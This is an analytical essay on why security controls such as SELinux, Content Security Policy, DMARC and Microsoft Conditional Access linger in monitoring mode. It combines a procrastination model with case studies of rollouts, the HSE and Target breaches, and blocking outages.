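A rollout can stall even when the whole burden falls on the administrator, who knows that enforcement is worthwhile. Economists model this kind of delay as procrastination, which George Akerlof explained in 1991 partly by people's mistaken belief that they will act soon. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) develops the idea for a task that takes effort once and then brings a benefit in every later period. Enforcing a security control fits that description well, although neither work discusses security controls.

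In the model, people give extra weight to the present. If u₀ is a person's well-being today and u₁, u₂ and so on are their well-being on later days, they value the whole sequence as u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …). The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces value by the same proportion for each further day of delay. The factor β applies equally to every day after today, so if it is below 1, anything unpleasant looks smaller as soon as it moves from today to tomorrow.

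Suppose switching to enforcement takes an administrator 10 units of effort, once, and brings a gain of 0.5 units on every later day. Let β, the weight she gives the future relative to today, be 0.9, and for simplicity let δ, her day-to-day discount factor, be 1. The gains equal the effort after 20 days, so she should clearly switch.

If she switches today, the burden feels like 10 units. If she plans to switch tomorrow, it feels like 9, because she discounts tomorrow by a tenth. Waiting therefore saves her 1 unit, but she loses one day's benefit of 0.5, which feels like 0.45. Tomorrow looks better by 0.55 units, so she waits. The next morning the numbers are the same, and she waits again. After 100 days she has lost 50 units of benefit to avoid a burden of 10.

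She has to believe each day that she will switch tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who believe this naive, and people who correctly predict their own behaviour sophisticated. A sophisticated administrator with the same preferences would see that "tomorrow" might mean next month. She would delay by two days at most, because waiting two days would lose benefits that feel like 0.9 units, slightly less than the 1 unit she saves, while waiting three would lose 1.35. O'Donoghue and Rabin had argued in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that a small bias towards the present can severely harm naive people when the burden of a task comes before its benefits.

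The model also gives a reason to limit how often a team may change a setting. Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish it later. In the example, an administrator who may switch to enforcement on any day never does. If her company allowed such changes only once every 90 days, she would switch at once, because missing today's opportunity would lose benefits that feel like 40.5 units.

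Adding a better option can also cause delay. Suppose a website owner could enforce a loose policy that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 0.5 units a day. Waiting a day would save 0.4 and lose 0.45, so the owner does it today. But suppose a consultant first describes a strict policy that takes 10 units of effort and brings a benefit of 0.8 a day. Over a year the strict policy is much better, so the owner plans to introduce it instead. Waiting a day now saves 1 and loses only 0.72, so the owner keeps putting off the strict policy and doesn't enforce the loose one either.

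O'Donoghue and Rabin get this result by assuming that a person can complete only one of the tasks, and only once. A website owner can enforce the loose policy today and tighten it later, so anyone who recommends a strict policy should probably recommend both steps.

People don't necessarily act sooner when delay makes a job larger. Suppose wrong file labels add 0.2 units a day to the work of returning a permissive SELinux machine to enforcement. At the start, waiting a day saves the administrator 0.82 units in her own estimation, against 0.45 lost. By the time the job has grown to 30 units, waiting a day saves 2.82, more than three times as much, so she is more tempted to wait even though the delay made the job larger.

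None of the studies described so far measured β for a security administrator, and a committee may not behave like one person. Some teams have also forgotten the control rather than postponed enforcing it. Repeated missed dates would be better evidence for the model than a long trial would. The two Australian agencies that broke their promise to comply during 2016 may have been over-optimistic in the way the model describes, or may have told the parliamentary committee what it wanted to hear.

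### When waiting is sound

Waiting can be the best strategy when the cost of a task changes over time, according to an economics paper on procrastination co-written by Hyndman (2019). Delay counts as procrastination only if it is needless and harmful.

The simplest case is a trial that is still turning up legitimate activity the policy omits. Enforcement would reveal the same omissions, but through failures and complaints. Using the units from the procrastination example, suppose that finding an omission in the log instead is worth 2 units, and that enforcement gains 0.5 a day. Waiting is then worthwhile while the log reveals more than one new omission every four days. On page B, that would have been true for the first two days. Waiting up to 12 more days would have revealed little besides a YouTube video.

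The difference can be much larger than 2 units for a payment page or a hospital's drug records. Complaints aren't a dependable substitute for the log. Weissbacher and colleagues compared their crawler's results with GitHub's enforced policy and found that the policy was blocking some content on GitHub's own blog. An early false block can also end the whole rollout. The researchers saw users of phpMyAdmin, a database tool that comes with an enforced policy, run into trouble with blocked images. The usual advice was to switch the policy off, although correcting it would have kept some protection. If one bad week is likely to have that effect, the simple sum understates the value of a longer trial.

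Waiting can also make sense when the work is about to get easier. In 2014 the engineers at large sites didn't want to remove all their inline scripts, and they hoped that nonces and hashes, then still in draft, would make this unnecessary. Browsers later adopted both. A site owner who waited for them could tell when they had arrived. On the BBC's pages, waiting would have brought no comparable change as long as advertisements kept loading in the same way.

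If false blocks will always do more harm than the attacks a control would stop, the administrator has a good reason not to enforce it. But she has no reason to keep calling it a trial, since more log entries won't change that decision. She can withdraw the control, narrow it to the machines where enforcement is worthwhile, or deliberately keep it for detection.

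## Rollouts that reached enforcement and what ended the trial

Google, GitHub, Pinterest, Microsoft and the United States government have each taken a control out of monitoring mode or made others do so. Google and the government could give orders to the people running the control. Microsoft changed its customers' settings unless they objected, and GitHub and Pinterest switched voluntarily. Most of these rollouts began with a loose policy or with the parts least likely to break, so the date enforcement began is a poor guide to how much the control was blocking.

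### Android

The US National Security Agency, which first released SELinux, published a version for Android in January 2012. According to the Android Open Source Project, SELinux was permissive in Android 4.3, partly enforced in 4.4 and fully enforced from 5.0.

Two talks by Stephen Smalley, who worked on the NSA project, show what happened between those releases. He counted confined domains, whose policy lists the specific actions a program may take. An unconfined domain may do nearly anything, so enforcing its policy changes little. The first row comes from his *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (2014) and the others from his *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* (2014).

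| Version | Date | Confined domains |
|---|---|---|
| Android 4.3 | July 2013 | None |
| Android 4.4 | October 2013 | 4 of 47 |
| Developer preview of 5.0 | 2014 | 49 of 61 |
| Public source code before 5.0 | 2014 | 62 of 65 |

The first four were `installd`, which installs apps; `netd`, which manages the network; `vold`, which manages storage; and `zygote`, which starts every app. `installd` has some administrator rights and the others have full rights, so an attacker who took over any of the four could do great damage. They are also part of Android itself, so Google could presumably foresee most of what they would do, which it couldn't for other companies' apps.

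Google's rules for manufacturers reflected this difference. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 4.4 Compatibility Definition*, which sets the requirements for Android-compatible devices, required manufacturers to enforce the policy for the domains that Google itself enforced. It recommended permissive mode for other companies' apps so that the apps would keep working. It also required devices to be able to receive a new SELinux policy without a full system update, which would have let a manufacturer correct a false block quickly.

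A year later Google removed the exception. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 5.0 Compatibility Definition* required enforcement in every domain, including those a manufacturer had created for its own programs. Manufacturers also had to pass Google's compatibility tests with the final software they meant to ship. In *Security-Enhanced Linux in Android* (2014), the project warned them that they would have to understand SELinux better to produce compatible devices. The project's rules for Android 12.1, in *9.7. Security Features*, still banned permissive domains.

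If Google had only required enforcement, a manufacturer could have complied with a policy that allowed everything. Google prevented this with "neverallow" rules, which define what no policy may permit. A policy that breaks one won't compile. In one of Smalley's examples, a program on a Nexus 5 phone needed to read and write the modem's storage partitions directly. The obvious rule would have given it direct access to all of the phone's storage, which a neverallow rule forbids. The solution was to give the modem's partitions their own label and allow the program to access only those.

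A phone could still meet the enforcement requirement with a loose policy. Developers could mark an unfinished domain so that it was permissive in test versions of the software but enforced and unconfined in the version for customers, where its policy blocked little. Websites that enforce a policy with `unsafe-inline` have much the same problem. On Android, though, the number of unconfined domains fell quickly, and Google kept removing permissions from the rest. By the time of Smalley's later count, even an unconfined program could no longer read the kernel's memory or switch SELinux to permissive mode.

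That last restriction removed the fallback that Linux administrators have in `setenforce 0`. Android's developers also addressed incorrect file labels, which make it hard to return a neglected server to enforcement. The phone relabels its files automatically when an update changes the labelling rules.

Samsung shipped the Galaxy S4 in April 2013 with SELinux in permissive mode, then switched it to enforcing mode in an update that October. According to Smalley, Samsung left no domain permissive and only two unconfined, about a year before Google required anything comparable. Samsung had made SELinux part of KNOX, the security product it announced in February 2013, so it had a commercial reason to make the control work. Google's requirement probably mattered more for manufacturers without a similar product to sell.

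Google's requirement ended the trial in new versions of Android but didn't change phones already in use. A phone that never received an update beyond 4.3 stayed permissive unless its manufacturer had switched to enforcing mode itself, as Samsung did.

Smalley reports that even SELinux's partial enforcement in Android 4.4 prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw in `vold` that had existed since 2010 and that Google fixed only in version 4.4.3. He was describing his own project's success, though, and in his talks he doesn't count the apps or features that enforcement broke. The rollout shows that many manufacturers could fully enforce SELinux, but not how much disruption they accepted to do so.

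### GitHub, Pinterest and other websites

The code-hosting site GitHub announced its Content Security Policy in April 2013 (GitHub, *Content Security Policy*, 2013). The archive that Roth and colleagues used has no record of the policy until that November, so their dates for other sites may also be some months late.

According to the announcement, turning the header on was easy, and preparing the site for it was the real challenge. Most of GitHub's inline scripts passed settings to particular pages, so the company had to find another way to do this before it could ban inline scripts. None of the GitHub policies that Roth and colleagues found used `unsafe-inline`. They also don't mention a report-only stage, although the archive would have missed a short one.

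GitHub's first policy was loose in other respects. Report URI notes that it contained `default-src *`, which allows content from any address unless a more specific rule applies. GitHub restricted scripts, where an attack does the most harm, and left much of the rest for later. Report URI concludes that it is better to enforce an imperfect policy than to wait for a perfect one. The company sells services to sites that use these policies, but GitHub's case fits its advice.

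GitHub then shortened its list of script sources by changing the site. In November 2013 the list had five entries, including Google Analytics, which measures visits. In October 2014 GitHub stopped using that service and moved its own files to two of its subdomains. From October 2015 it served all its scripts from one address, the only entry left on the list. A site owner who can remove a supplier doesn't have to keep up with the supplier's changes.

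The work still took about three years. GitHub (2016) called the policy its most effective protection against injected content but said its use of the policy was still evolving. GitHub (2017) said the policy had begun to feel relatively stable the previous year, but declined to call it finished.

Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, followed the published instructions more closely. It began in report-only mode in February 2014, added to its list of allowed hosts during the trial, and started enforcing the policy that July. But the enforced policy allowed 15 sites and included `unsafe-inline`, so it offered little protection against injected scripts. That changed in May 2017, when Pinterest adopted nonces and `strict-dynamic`, an instruction that lets an approved script load others without a separate entry for each.

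Pinterest took three years and three months to get from its first trial to a policy with real restrictions on scripts, and Airbnb took three years and four months. Pinterest had an enforced policy for most of that time, while Airbnb switched back and forth. GitHub took about as long to reach stability. Three sites are too few to establish a normal duration, but they suggest that a large site shouldn't expect to finish in a few months.

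Pinterest later began using its Content Security Policy to protect privacy as well. Devin Lundberg, an engineer there, describes in *Using Content Security Policy for Privacy* (2023) how the company varies the policy by user type and consent to limit which outside companies can receive data about each user. The policy also gave Pinterest a better inventory of third-party code on its site. The privacy team therefore has its own reason to keep the policy accurate, apart from defending against script injection.

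Flickr, a photo-sharing site, shows that enforcing a loose policy doesn't guarantee steady progress. It enforced its first policy, which included `unsafe-inline`, in October 2015. In 2017 it tested nonces in report-only mode and enabled them in July, but went back and forth three times before they stayed on in August. It began testing `strict-dynamic` in report-only mode in March 2018 and was still testing it when the archive study ended in December. That part of the rollout may have stalled, although the rollout as a whole had not.

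Roth and colleagues caution that GitHub, Pinterest and Flickr are major companies with considerable time and money to spend on their policies.

GOV.UK, the British government's website, ran its Content Security Policy (CSP) in report-only mode for years before switching to enforcement in 2023. Report URI's *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years* says the team moved about 15 applications to enforcement one at a time. A mistake in one application would have left the others working, so it was less likely to end the whole rollout. Someone who checked the site's header in 2022 might reasonably have thought the rollout had stalled. The team also published its decision and a manual for developers, so later staff can find out why the policy exists.

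*How we enabled Content Security Policy for everyone* (2026) describes how Buttondown, a small email newsletter company, switched from report-only mode to enforcement. For the final step, an engineer only had to delete "-Report-Only" from the header's name. In the first few months of enforcement, the only problems came from new kinds of embedded content, and the company found them easy to fix. Buttondown published the account partly because it had found few by other companies that had made the switch. Companies that tried and gave up presumably write about it even less, so published accounts are likely to make the switch look easier than it usually is.

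### An order to federal agencies

In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave American federal agencies 90 days to publish DMARC records with at least p=none for their mail domains and a year to reach p=reject. Agencies could therefore run a trial of about nine months, with an end date set from the start.

Before the order, fewer than 10% of federal domains rejected forged mail. At the deadline, email security companies put the share at between about 60% and 81%. They used different lists of domains, which may explain much of the difference. They also sold help with DMARC, so they had an interest in showing both progress and unfinished work. A government count based on a complete list would be more reliable, but even the lowest estimate is a very large increase for one year.

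The percentages make the change look more difficult than it was, because many of the domains at p=reject sent no mail. Suppose an agency owns 50 domains and sends mail from five of them. It can set the other 45 to p=reject in an afternoon, since they have no legitimate mail to lose, and report that 90% of its domains comply. The remaining five send the mail that citizens expect to receive. Protecting the 45 is still useful, because a forger can put any government address in the "From" line. But doing so doesn't show that the agency has solved the problem that keeps other organisations at p=none.

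A better measure would be the share of mail-sending domains at p=reject, or the share of federal mail sent from those domains. The totals don't provide enough information to calculate either.

Popular domains outside the government changed far more slowly. In October 2017, Hu and Wang found about 0.6% of the million most popular domains at p=reject. In June 2026, almost nine years after the order, Helme's crawl found about 11% of responding sites at p=reject, still far below the level federal domains had reached within one year. Both percentages count domains with no DMARC record in the total, so they are lower than the percentage of published DMARC records set to p=reject.

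The two groups aren't equivalent, because federal agencies may own more silent domains and have larger IT departments than the owner of a typical website. But both had access to the same technology, and nothing in the federal domains' earlier record suggests they were about to change on their own. The order is the most likely explanation for most of the rise.

### Microsoft's timed switch

Microsoft used a different kind of deadline for Conditional Access, which checks each attempted sign-in to an organisation's Microsoft services against the organisation's own rules. A common rule requires multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone in addition to a password. Conditional Access also has a report-only mode.

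Despite years of encouragement, most accounts still lacked multifactor authentication. A Microsoft executive said in 2022 that 26% of all Microsoft 365 accounts and 34% of administrators' accounts used it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft-Managed Conditional Access Policies Coming to Eligible Tenants*. In November 2023 Microsoft announced that it would create up to three policies for organisations with suitable licences. Each would start in report-only mode and switch automatically to enforcement after 90 days unless an administrator set it to "Off".

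Microsoft then changed the length of the trial several times:

| Date | Time in report-only mode before Microsoft may turn the policy on |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 90 days |
| March 2024 | More than 90 days for the first three policies |
| May 2026 | At least 45 days |
| August 2026 | At least 30 days |

The March 2024 extension came after some customers asked for more time. In *Act now*, Microsoft's announcement of the change, Gupta (2024) promised them 28 days' notice before the switch but gave no new date, which left their trial open-ended for the time being.

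By May 2026, Microsoft had again documented a fixed minimum, half the earlier one, and warned that it might turn on some policies even sooner. Entra.News' *Managed policies may enable after 30 days, with high-risk remediation scope clarified*, an AI-generated digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports the further cut to 30 days. The shorter period may mean that the earlier switches to enforcement caused little trouble, but it could equally reflect greater concern about attacks.

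Microsoft also reduces the risk of false blocks by choosing whom each policy covers. It doesn't automatically enforce a policy where an organisation already has an equal or stricter one. The policy for risky sign-ins covers only a selected group of people who can already use multifactor authentication if the organisation has too few licences for everyone or some staff haven't set it up. Administrators can exclude emergency accounts so that a faulty policy can't lock out everyone able to correct it.

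Gupta reported in March 2024 that more than 500,000 organisations had the policies in report-only mode. By then, the policies that administrators had turned on or adapted protected over 900,000 users. That is fewer than two users per organisation, but one of the three policies covers only administrators, so many organisations would have had few people to protect. The announcement doesn't include the number of users the policies would have covered if every organisation had turned them on.

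The 900,000 figure also doesn't measure the effect of the automatic switch, because the first three policies had not yet reached it. It reflects what administrators did when Microsoft gave them a finished policy and a date, though some might have acted without the date. Evaluating the switch would require Microsoft to publish how many policies the switch turned on, how many were still on a year later and how many people lost access to their accounts.

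A count of organisations that opted out could also overstate how many refused enforcement, because some may already have enforced similar rules. One administrator who commented on Gupta's announcement couldn't add a new employee to Microsoft's policies, so the administrator disabled them and kept a similar set that the organisation had enforced for years.

With the timed switch, the policy is enforced if the administrator does nothing, so someone who always plans to enforce it tomorrow, as in the earlier model of procrastination, ends up with enforcement. But an administrator who gets nervous as the date approaches can set the policy to "Off", intending to return to it after the busy season. The documentation gives no expiry date for this opt-out, so an administrator who keeps postponing could end up without even a log.

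Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature for home users, blocks programs that Microsoft can't establish as safe. It also starts in an evaluation mode, in which it blocks nothing. Windows observes how the person uses the computer, then turns the control on, or turns it off if it would interfere too often. Either way, the trial ends without anyone having to read a log. People who run unusual programs are the most likely to lose the protection, though some of them may need it most.

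### A mandate that monitoring satisfies

Google and Yahoo introduced rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google applied its rules to anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must publish a DMARC record, but p=none is enough. A retailer with no DMARC record can add one, keep sending its newsletter and stay at p=none indefinitely.

The rules require a bulk sender's own messages to pass the DMARC check, so the retailer has to correct the faults that would later cause false blocks. It might then find p=reject fairly easy to adopt, but the rules give it no reason to do so, and it has already satisfied the email providers who could have insisted.

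Google and Yahoo had good reason not to require p=reject immediately, because many senders would probably have lost legitimate mail and the providers' own users would have complained. The federal order dealt with the same risk by accepting p=none in the first stage and setting a date for the second. The bulk-sender rules contain only the first stage, so a rise in DMARC records after 2024 could reflect compliance without any increase in enforcement.

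### Dates, control and comparison

Setting a deadline can help a rollout reach enforcement, but it isn't always enough, and some rollouts succeed without an outside deadline. The Australian government set a deadline of mid-2014, yet agencies failed six of the ten assessments in the first three audits after it. GitHub and Pinterest reached enforcement with no deadline from outside.

Outsiders could check compliance with the American order more easily than with the Australian one. Anyone can look up every federal domain's DMARC record in a few minutes, and several companies published the totals. The Australian auditors had to visit each agency, and they covered only three to seven at a time. Google was in an even stronger position, because a manufacturer had to pass the tests before it could ship a compatible phone. But the controls also differ in difficulty. Application control affects every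 program that staff use, while a domain that sends no mail needs one line of text, so easier checking can't fully explain the difference in results.

Being able to change whatever the policy might break seems to matter at least as much. GitHub could move its scripts and drop an outside service. Android's developers could change programs that conflicted with the policy, and Smalley mentions one they rewrote so that it no longer needed access to the kernel's memory. The IBM team that asked Red Hat about permissive mode, by contrast, couldn't change its customers' software and had made its own SELinux policy difficult to update. A deadline would have put pressure on that team without making either change possible.

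Google, GOV.UK and Flickr all began enforcing before their rollouts were complete, which supports starting with one domain, one application or a looser policy. Airbnb kept its loose policy for two and a half years, which shows the risk of relying on this approach alone. Google avoided a similar delay partly by making the next stage compulsory in the following release. Websites have no equivalent requirement, so someone inside the company has to keep the work going.

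These explanations rest on a small number of cases, most of them well known because they succeeded. Of the 449 sites in Roth and colleagues' study that tested a restriction on content, 319 never enforced one. Nobody has established how many of those 319 had a capable team, an internal deadline or a plan to proceed in stages. If they had these advantages as often as the successful sites did, the advantages would explain little about why some sites reached enforcement.

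The federal order is better evidence because it allows a before-and-after comparison and a comparison with a large group of domains that received no such order. It still doesn't separate the effect of the date from the effects of the public scoreboard, the issuing department's authority or the large number of silent domains, because all of these were present at the same time.

Microsoft could separate at least some of these effects by randomly giving new policies a trial of 30 days in some organisations and 90 in others, then comparing how many opt out, how many people lose access and how many policies are still on a year later. It could also keep a third group in report-only mode with the same notices but no automatic switch, if it was willing to leave those organisations less protected during the test. If the 90-day group had no fewer lockouts than the 30-day group, the extra two months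 would have delayed protection without making the switch safer.

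## Breaches under monitoring and outages under enforcement

Official reports describe attacks on Ireland's public health service, the American retailer Target and specialists on North Korea that a security system logged but did not stop. Only the attack on the North Korea specialists involved a default-deny control. The health service and Target relied on software that looks for known malicious files and behaviour, so their cases are evidence about the value of logging, but not about how well an enforced default-deny policy would have worked. Microsoft, however, has documented two faults in which blocking disrupted its customers' work.

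### The Irish health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and had more than 70,000 computers and other devices in 2021. On 16 March that year, criminals emailed a malicious Excel file to an HSE employee, who opened it two days later. The accounting and consulting firm PwC reconstructed what followed in a review for the HSE's board, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

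On 31 March, the antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike, which attackers use to control other people's machines, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands but did not block them, and nobody investigated. The attackers did little more until 7 May, when they began to take over the HSE's servers.

| Date in May 2021 | What the antivirus software logged | What people did |
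|---|---|---|
| Friday 7 | Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | Nobody at the HSE noticed |
| Monday 10 | Cobalt Strike on two systems at Hospital C | Hospital C asked its security supplier about the alerts, and the supplier told it the risk was low |
| Wednesday 12 | Further alerts on HSE servers | The HSE's supplier raised two servers with its security team, which ran scans; Hospital A warned the HSE of an attack |
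| Thursday 13 | Unhandled alerts on at least 16 HSE systems since 7 May | The supplier wrote again, and the security team asked for the servers to be restarted |

On 13 May the HSE also looked into Hospital A's warning and wrongly concluded that the attack was coming from Hospital A. At about 1 a.m. the next day, the attackers ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner can't use them.

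The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage. Staff went back to pen and paper, and 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but it took the HSE until mid-August to decrypt all its servers and until 21 September to restore about 99% of its applications.

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, compares these times with averages for such incidents. The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. The 57-day figure overstates the HSE's ability to detect attacks, because it noticed this one only when its files stopped opening.

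PwC doesn't claim that setting the antivirus software to block mode would have stopped the attack. On the first computer, the software's list of known threats hadn't been updated for more than a year. The attackers had secured their access to that computer eight days before the first detection, and they could have tried another tool if the software had blocked one. PwC also found serious gaps in 25 of the 28 protections it considers most effective against this kind of ransomware attack. On the servers, where the antivirus software was also set only to monitor, blocking might have slowed the attackers enough for somebody to notice them.

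PwC's finding about the response is firmer, because the attackers broke into seven hospitals in the same week and the hospitals reacted differently. The attackers ran ransomware at all of them except Hospital A, where antivirus software deleted malicious files on several systems on 11 May. The next day, the hospital hired incident specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall rules. The Department of Health, a separate organisation, heard from its security supplier on 13 May and quickly installed a tool that blocked the ransomware on the great majority of its systems. PwC judged that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way.

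One hospital and one department make a small comparison, and PwC neither reviewed the department's case nor repeated the technical investigation. But few breach reports offer any comparison at all. In both places the alert was useful because it led people to start blocking things. (Hospital A still lost its radiotherapy service for a time, presumably because it depended on the shared systems that the HSE had switched off.)

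### Target

The Target breach followed a similar course, though the evidence is weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) from press reports and published analyses, before Target had finished its own investigation. Their account of the alerts comes from *Bloomberg Businessweek*.

Attackers got into Target's network on 12 November 2013, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put a program on the tills that copied card details as customers paid. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November, the attackers installed a second program there to send the stolen data out, and a FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert. The system raised more alerts when they installed updated versions around midnight on 2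 December, the day card data started leaving the network.

FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to and didn't react to the alerts. The data flowed out for about two weeks. Target's executives testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Justice Department contacted the company on 12 December. Target removed most of the malware on 15 December. By then the attackers had details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

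Nobody has explained publicly why the team ignored the alerts. The committee's staff note that the alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and suggest that the team may have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many of them. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the team had turned off automatic deletion. A system that often raises false alarms would also delete legitimate files, which would be especially disruptive for a retailer in late November.

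The committee's staff name application control and a list of approved outside servers for file transfers as two default-deny controls that might have helped. With such a list, Target's network would have refused to send the data to an unlisted server in Russia, even if nobody had recognised the program sending it. The effectiveness of application control would have depended on how Target wrote its rules. The attackers had disguised their program as a product of BMC Software, a real supplier of business software, so a rule that approved programs by name might have let it run, while one that used file hashes would have blocked it.

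An assessor had certified Target as compliant with the card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before the attack.

### Invitations from a think tank

The North Korean case involves p=none, DMARC's monitoring mode. *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024), an advisory from the FBI, U.S. Department of State and NSA, attributes it to a group of state hackers known as Kimsuky. In late 2023 and early 2024, the group invited American officials and people at international organisations to speak at a workshop on North Korea policy. The invitation seemed to come from a real think tank and offered a $500 fee.

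The advisory reproduces the header of one of these messages, dated 1 January 2024. The message passed SPF and DKIM for a university's domain, because the hackers had apparently got into the university's email system. The "From" line showed the think tank's domain, and since neither check had passed for that domain, the message failed DMARC. The think tank had published p=none, and the receiving server noted the failure in the header and delivered the message to the inbox. Any reply would have gone to an account the hackers controlled.

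So the message carried a log entry from the moment it arrived, but in a part that few people ever open. The three agencies don't say whether the think tank had asked for aggregate reports. If it had, a report would have arrived after the invitation was delivered, and would have listed the sending servers and the number of messages, but not the recipients. The think tank could have published a general warning, but it couldn't have taken the message back or told the recipients directly to ignore it.

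The agencies recommend moving to p=quarantine or p=reject. Under either setting, the invitation would probably have landed in the spam folder or never arrived. The group would have lost the credibility of the think tank's real domain, which presumably made the invitation convincing, but it could have continued the campaign by writing from the university account under the university's name, or from a domain spelled slightly differently from the think tank's. The agencies list such misspelled domains among the warning signs.

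The advisory's other example, a false interview request from November 2023, used the domain of a news organisation that had no DMARC record. Only the think tank was monitoring, although both cases could be described as "weak DMARC". The agencies don't report whether anyone who received these two messages lost anything as a result.

### When blocking goes wrong

On 13 January 2023, office workers found that program shortcuts had vanished from the Start menu and taskbar. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Woodgate (2023) traced this to a rule in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software for Windows. The rule is meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. A faulty update to Defender's threat definitions made the rule match ordinary shortcut files, and Defender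 deleted them. Microsoft said the incident began at 08:51 UTC.

Customers whose rule was in audit mode kept their shortcuts. Microsoft told the others to switch to audit mode while it prepared a corrected update, then said they could safely return to block mode. The update didn't restore the deleted shortcuts, so Microsoft also published a repair script. By 23 January the script had reached version 5.0 and could recreate the shortcuts for many programs, but not all.

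Audit mode is most useful in a case like this, because an administrator could stop the damage without removing the rule. But each administrator then had to remember to switch the rule back, and Microsoft's post doesn't show how many did. If someone moved a rule to audit mode that Friday and forgot about it, it would now be a stalled rollout, more than three years after the reason for the switch disappeared.

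The Defender rule isn't default-deny, because it forbids one kind of behaviour and allows everything else. A more recent fault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, came closer to default-deny. Microsoft runs a recurring job in Azure that turns off anonymous access to storage accounts, so that only users who identify themselves can read their contents. Some of Microsoft's own accounts have to stay open because customers' virtual machines (rented computers that exist only as software) download add-on packages from them. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a data synchronisation problem on 2 February 2026 made the job close some of those accounts.

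Microsoft reported that from 19:46 UTC customers had trouble managing their virtual machines and installations of the add-on packages failed on a large scale. Singal reported in *Network World* that the disruption lasted more than ten hours in total, including a related failure of the service that programs on Azure use to prove their identity.

A trial in monitoring mode would probably not have prevented either outage. The Defender rule misfired because of a new update, and the Azure job because it picked the wrong accounts. A company could have kept the Defender rule in audit mode for all of 2022, found nothing wrong, switched to block mode on 1 January 2023 and lost its shortcuts twelve days later. Releasing each change to a few machines first and being able to reverse it quickly help against faults like these.

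Well-documented outages from an enforced application control or Content Security Policy are hard to find, but that doesn't mean outages of this kind are rare. If a policy blocks a shop's payment form for an afternoon, the shop loses some sales, corrects the policy and has no reason to publish an account. The phpMyAdmin users whose images disappeared got advice from other users, and there was no official inquiry.

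### When a log protects by itself

A violation log can prevent harm if somebody reads the entry, understands it and can stop what follows in time. The time available varied widely between the attacks.

| What the software logged | Harm that followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tools on the HSE's first computer, 31 March 2021 | Encryption, 14 May | 44 days |
| Cobalt Strike on HSE servers, 7 May 2021 | Encryption, 14 May | 7 days |
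| Data-stealing program at Target, 30 November 2013 | First card data leaves, 2 December | About 2 days |
| Failed DMARC check on the forged invitation | The invitation reaches the inbox | None |

The HSE had enough time but not enough skilled staff. It had about 15 full-time posts in cybersecurity, two of them held by students, and most of the staff had a background in general IT. Nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock. The first server alerts came on a Friday, the attackers entered three hospitals over the weekend, and the HSE's supplier didn't raise the alerts until Wednesday. Even then, the security team didn't recognise Cobalt Strike as a sign of a ransomware attack. It asked for scans and restarts, and didn't call on the emergency response service that the HSE had under contract.

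Hospital C read its log promptly and asked its supplier the right question. The supplier reassured the hospital because it believed the antivirus software had removed the threat, but according to PwC, the software had failed to quarantine the files. Paying an outside company to read the log is therefore not enough if that company misjudges the threat.

At Target, the two days between the first FireEye alert and the first theft were a weekend. A team that read alerts only on working days would have seen this one on Monday, the day the attackers began taking card data. Acting on it then would still have been worthwhile, because most of the theft had not yet happened.

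Whether a response comes in time also depends on which harm the organisation most wants to avoid. On 12 May, the day Hospital A called in its specialists, the attackers were already opening files, packing them into archives and trying to reach file-sharing websites. The hospital stopped the encryption but may have been too late to stop all of the theft. It could have restored encrypted files from a backup, but had no way to retrieve any medical records already stolen. Logging alone is therefore more defensible where damage builds up slowly and can be reversed. It is a poor choice where a single action does the harm, such as the arrival of a forged email or a malicious script reading a card number on a payment page.

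An organisation that relies on its log can test how fast it would react. It could start a harmless unlisted program, as the Australian auditors did with their calculator, at six o'clock on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes for someone to isolate the computer. A response on Tuesday would have been too late to prevent Target's first loss. If nobody responds, the log is useful only after an attack, as when antivirus records helped investigators establish when the HSE's attackers had been active.

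### Breaches that nobody investigated

These reports cover only cases where something went badly wrong, so a collection of them can mislead even if each is accurate. Suppose that 15 out of 20 breach reports mention a control left in monitoring mode. If three quarters of all organisations leave that control in monitoring mode, we would expect 15 out of 20 even if the setting made no difference. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how many organisations with the same setting had no breach.

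That comparison is at least possible for DMARC, because anyone can look up the policies of domains that attackers never used. Helme's crawl found that about half of published records were set to p=none. If p=none domains made up a much larger share of a large sample of successful forgeries, that would be decent evidence that the setting matters, provided the sample allowed for how attractive each domain is to forgers. Two messages in a government advisory are too few to show this.

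Successful blocking leaves even less of a record. When App Control blocks a malicious attachment, it logs event 3077, and the employee may complain that a file won't open. Nobody commissions a firm such as PwC to investigate whether the attachment would have led to a ransomware attack or done no harm.

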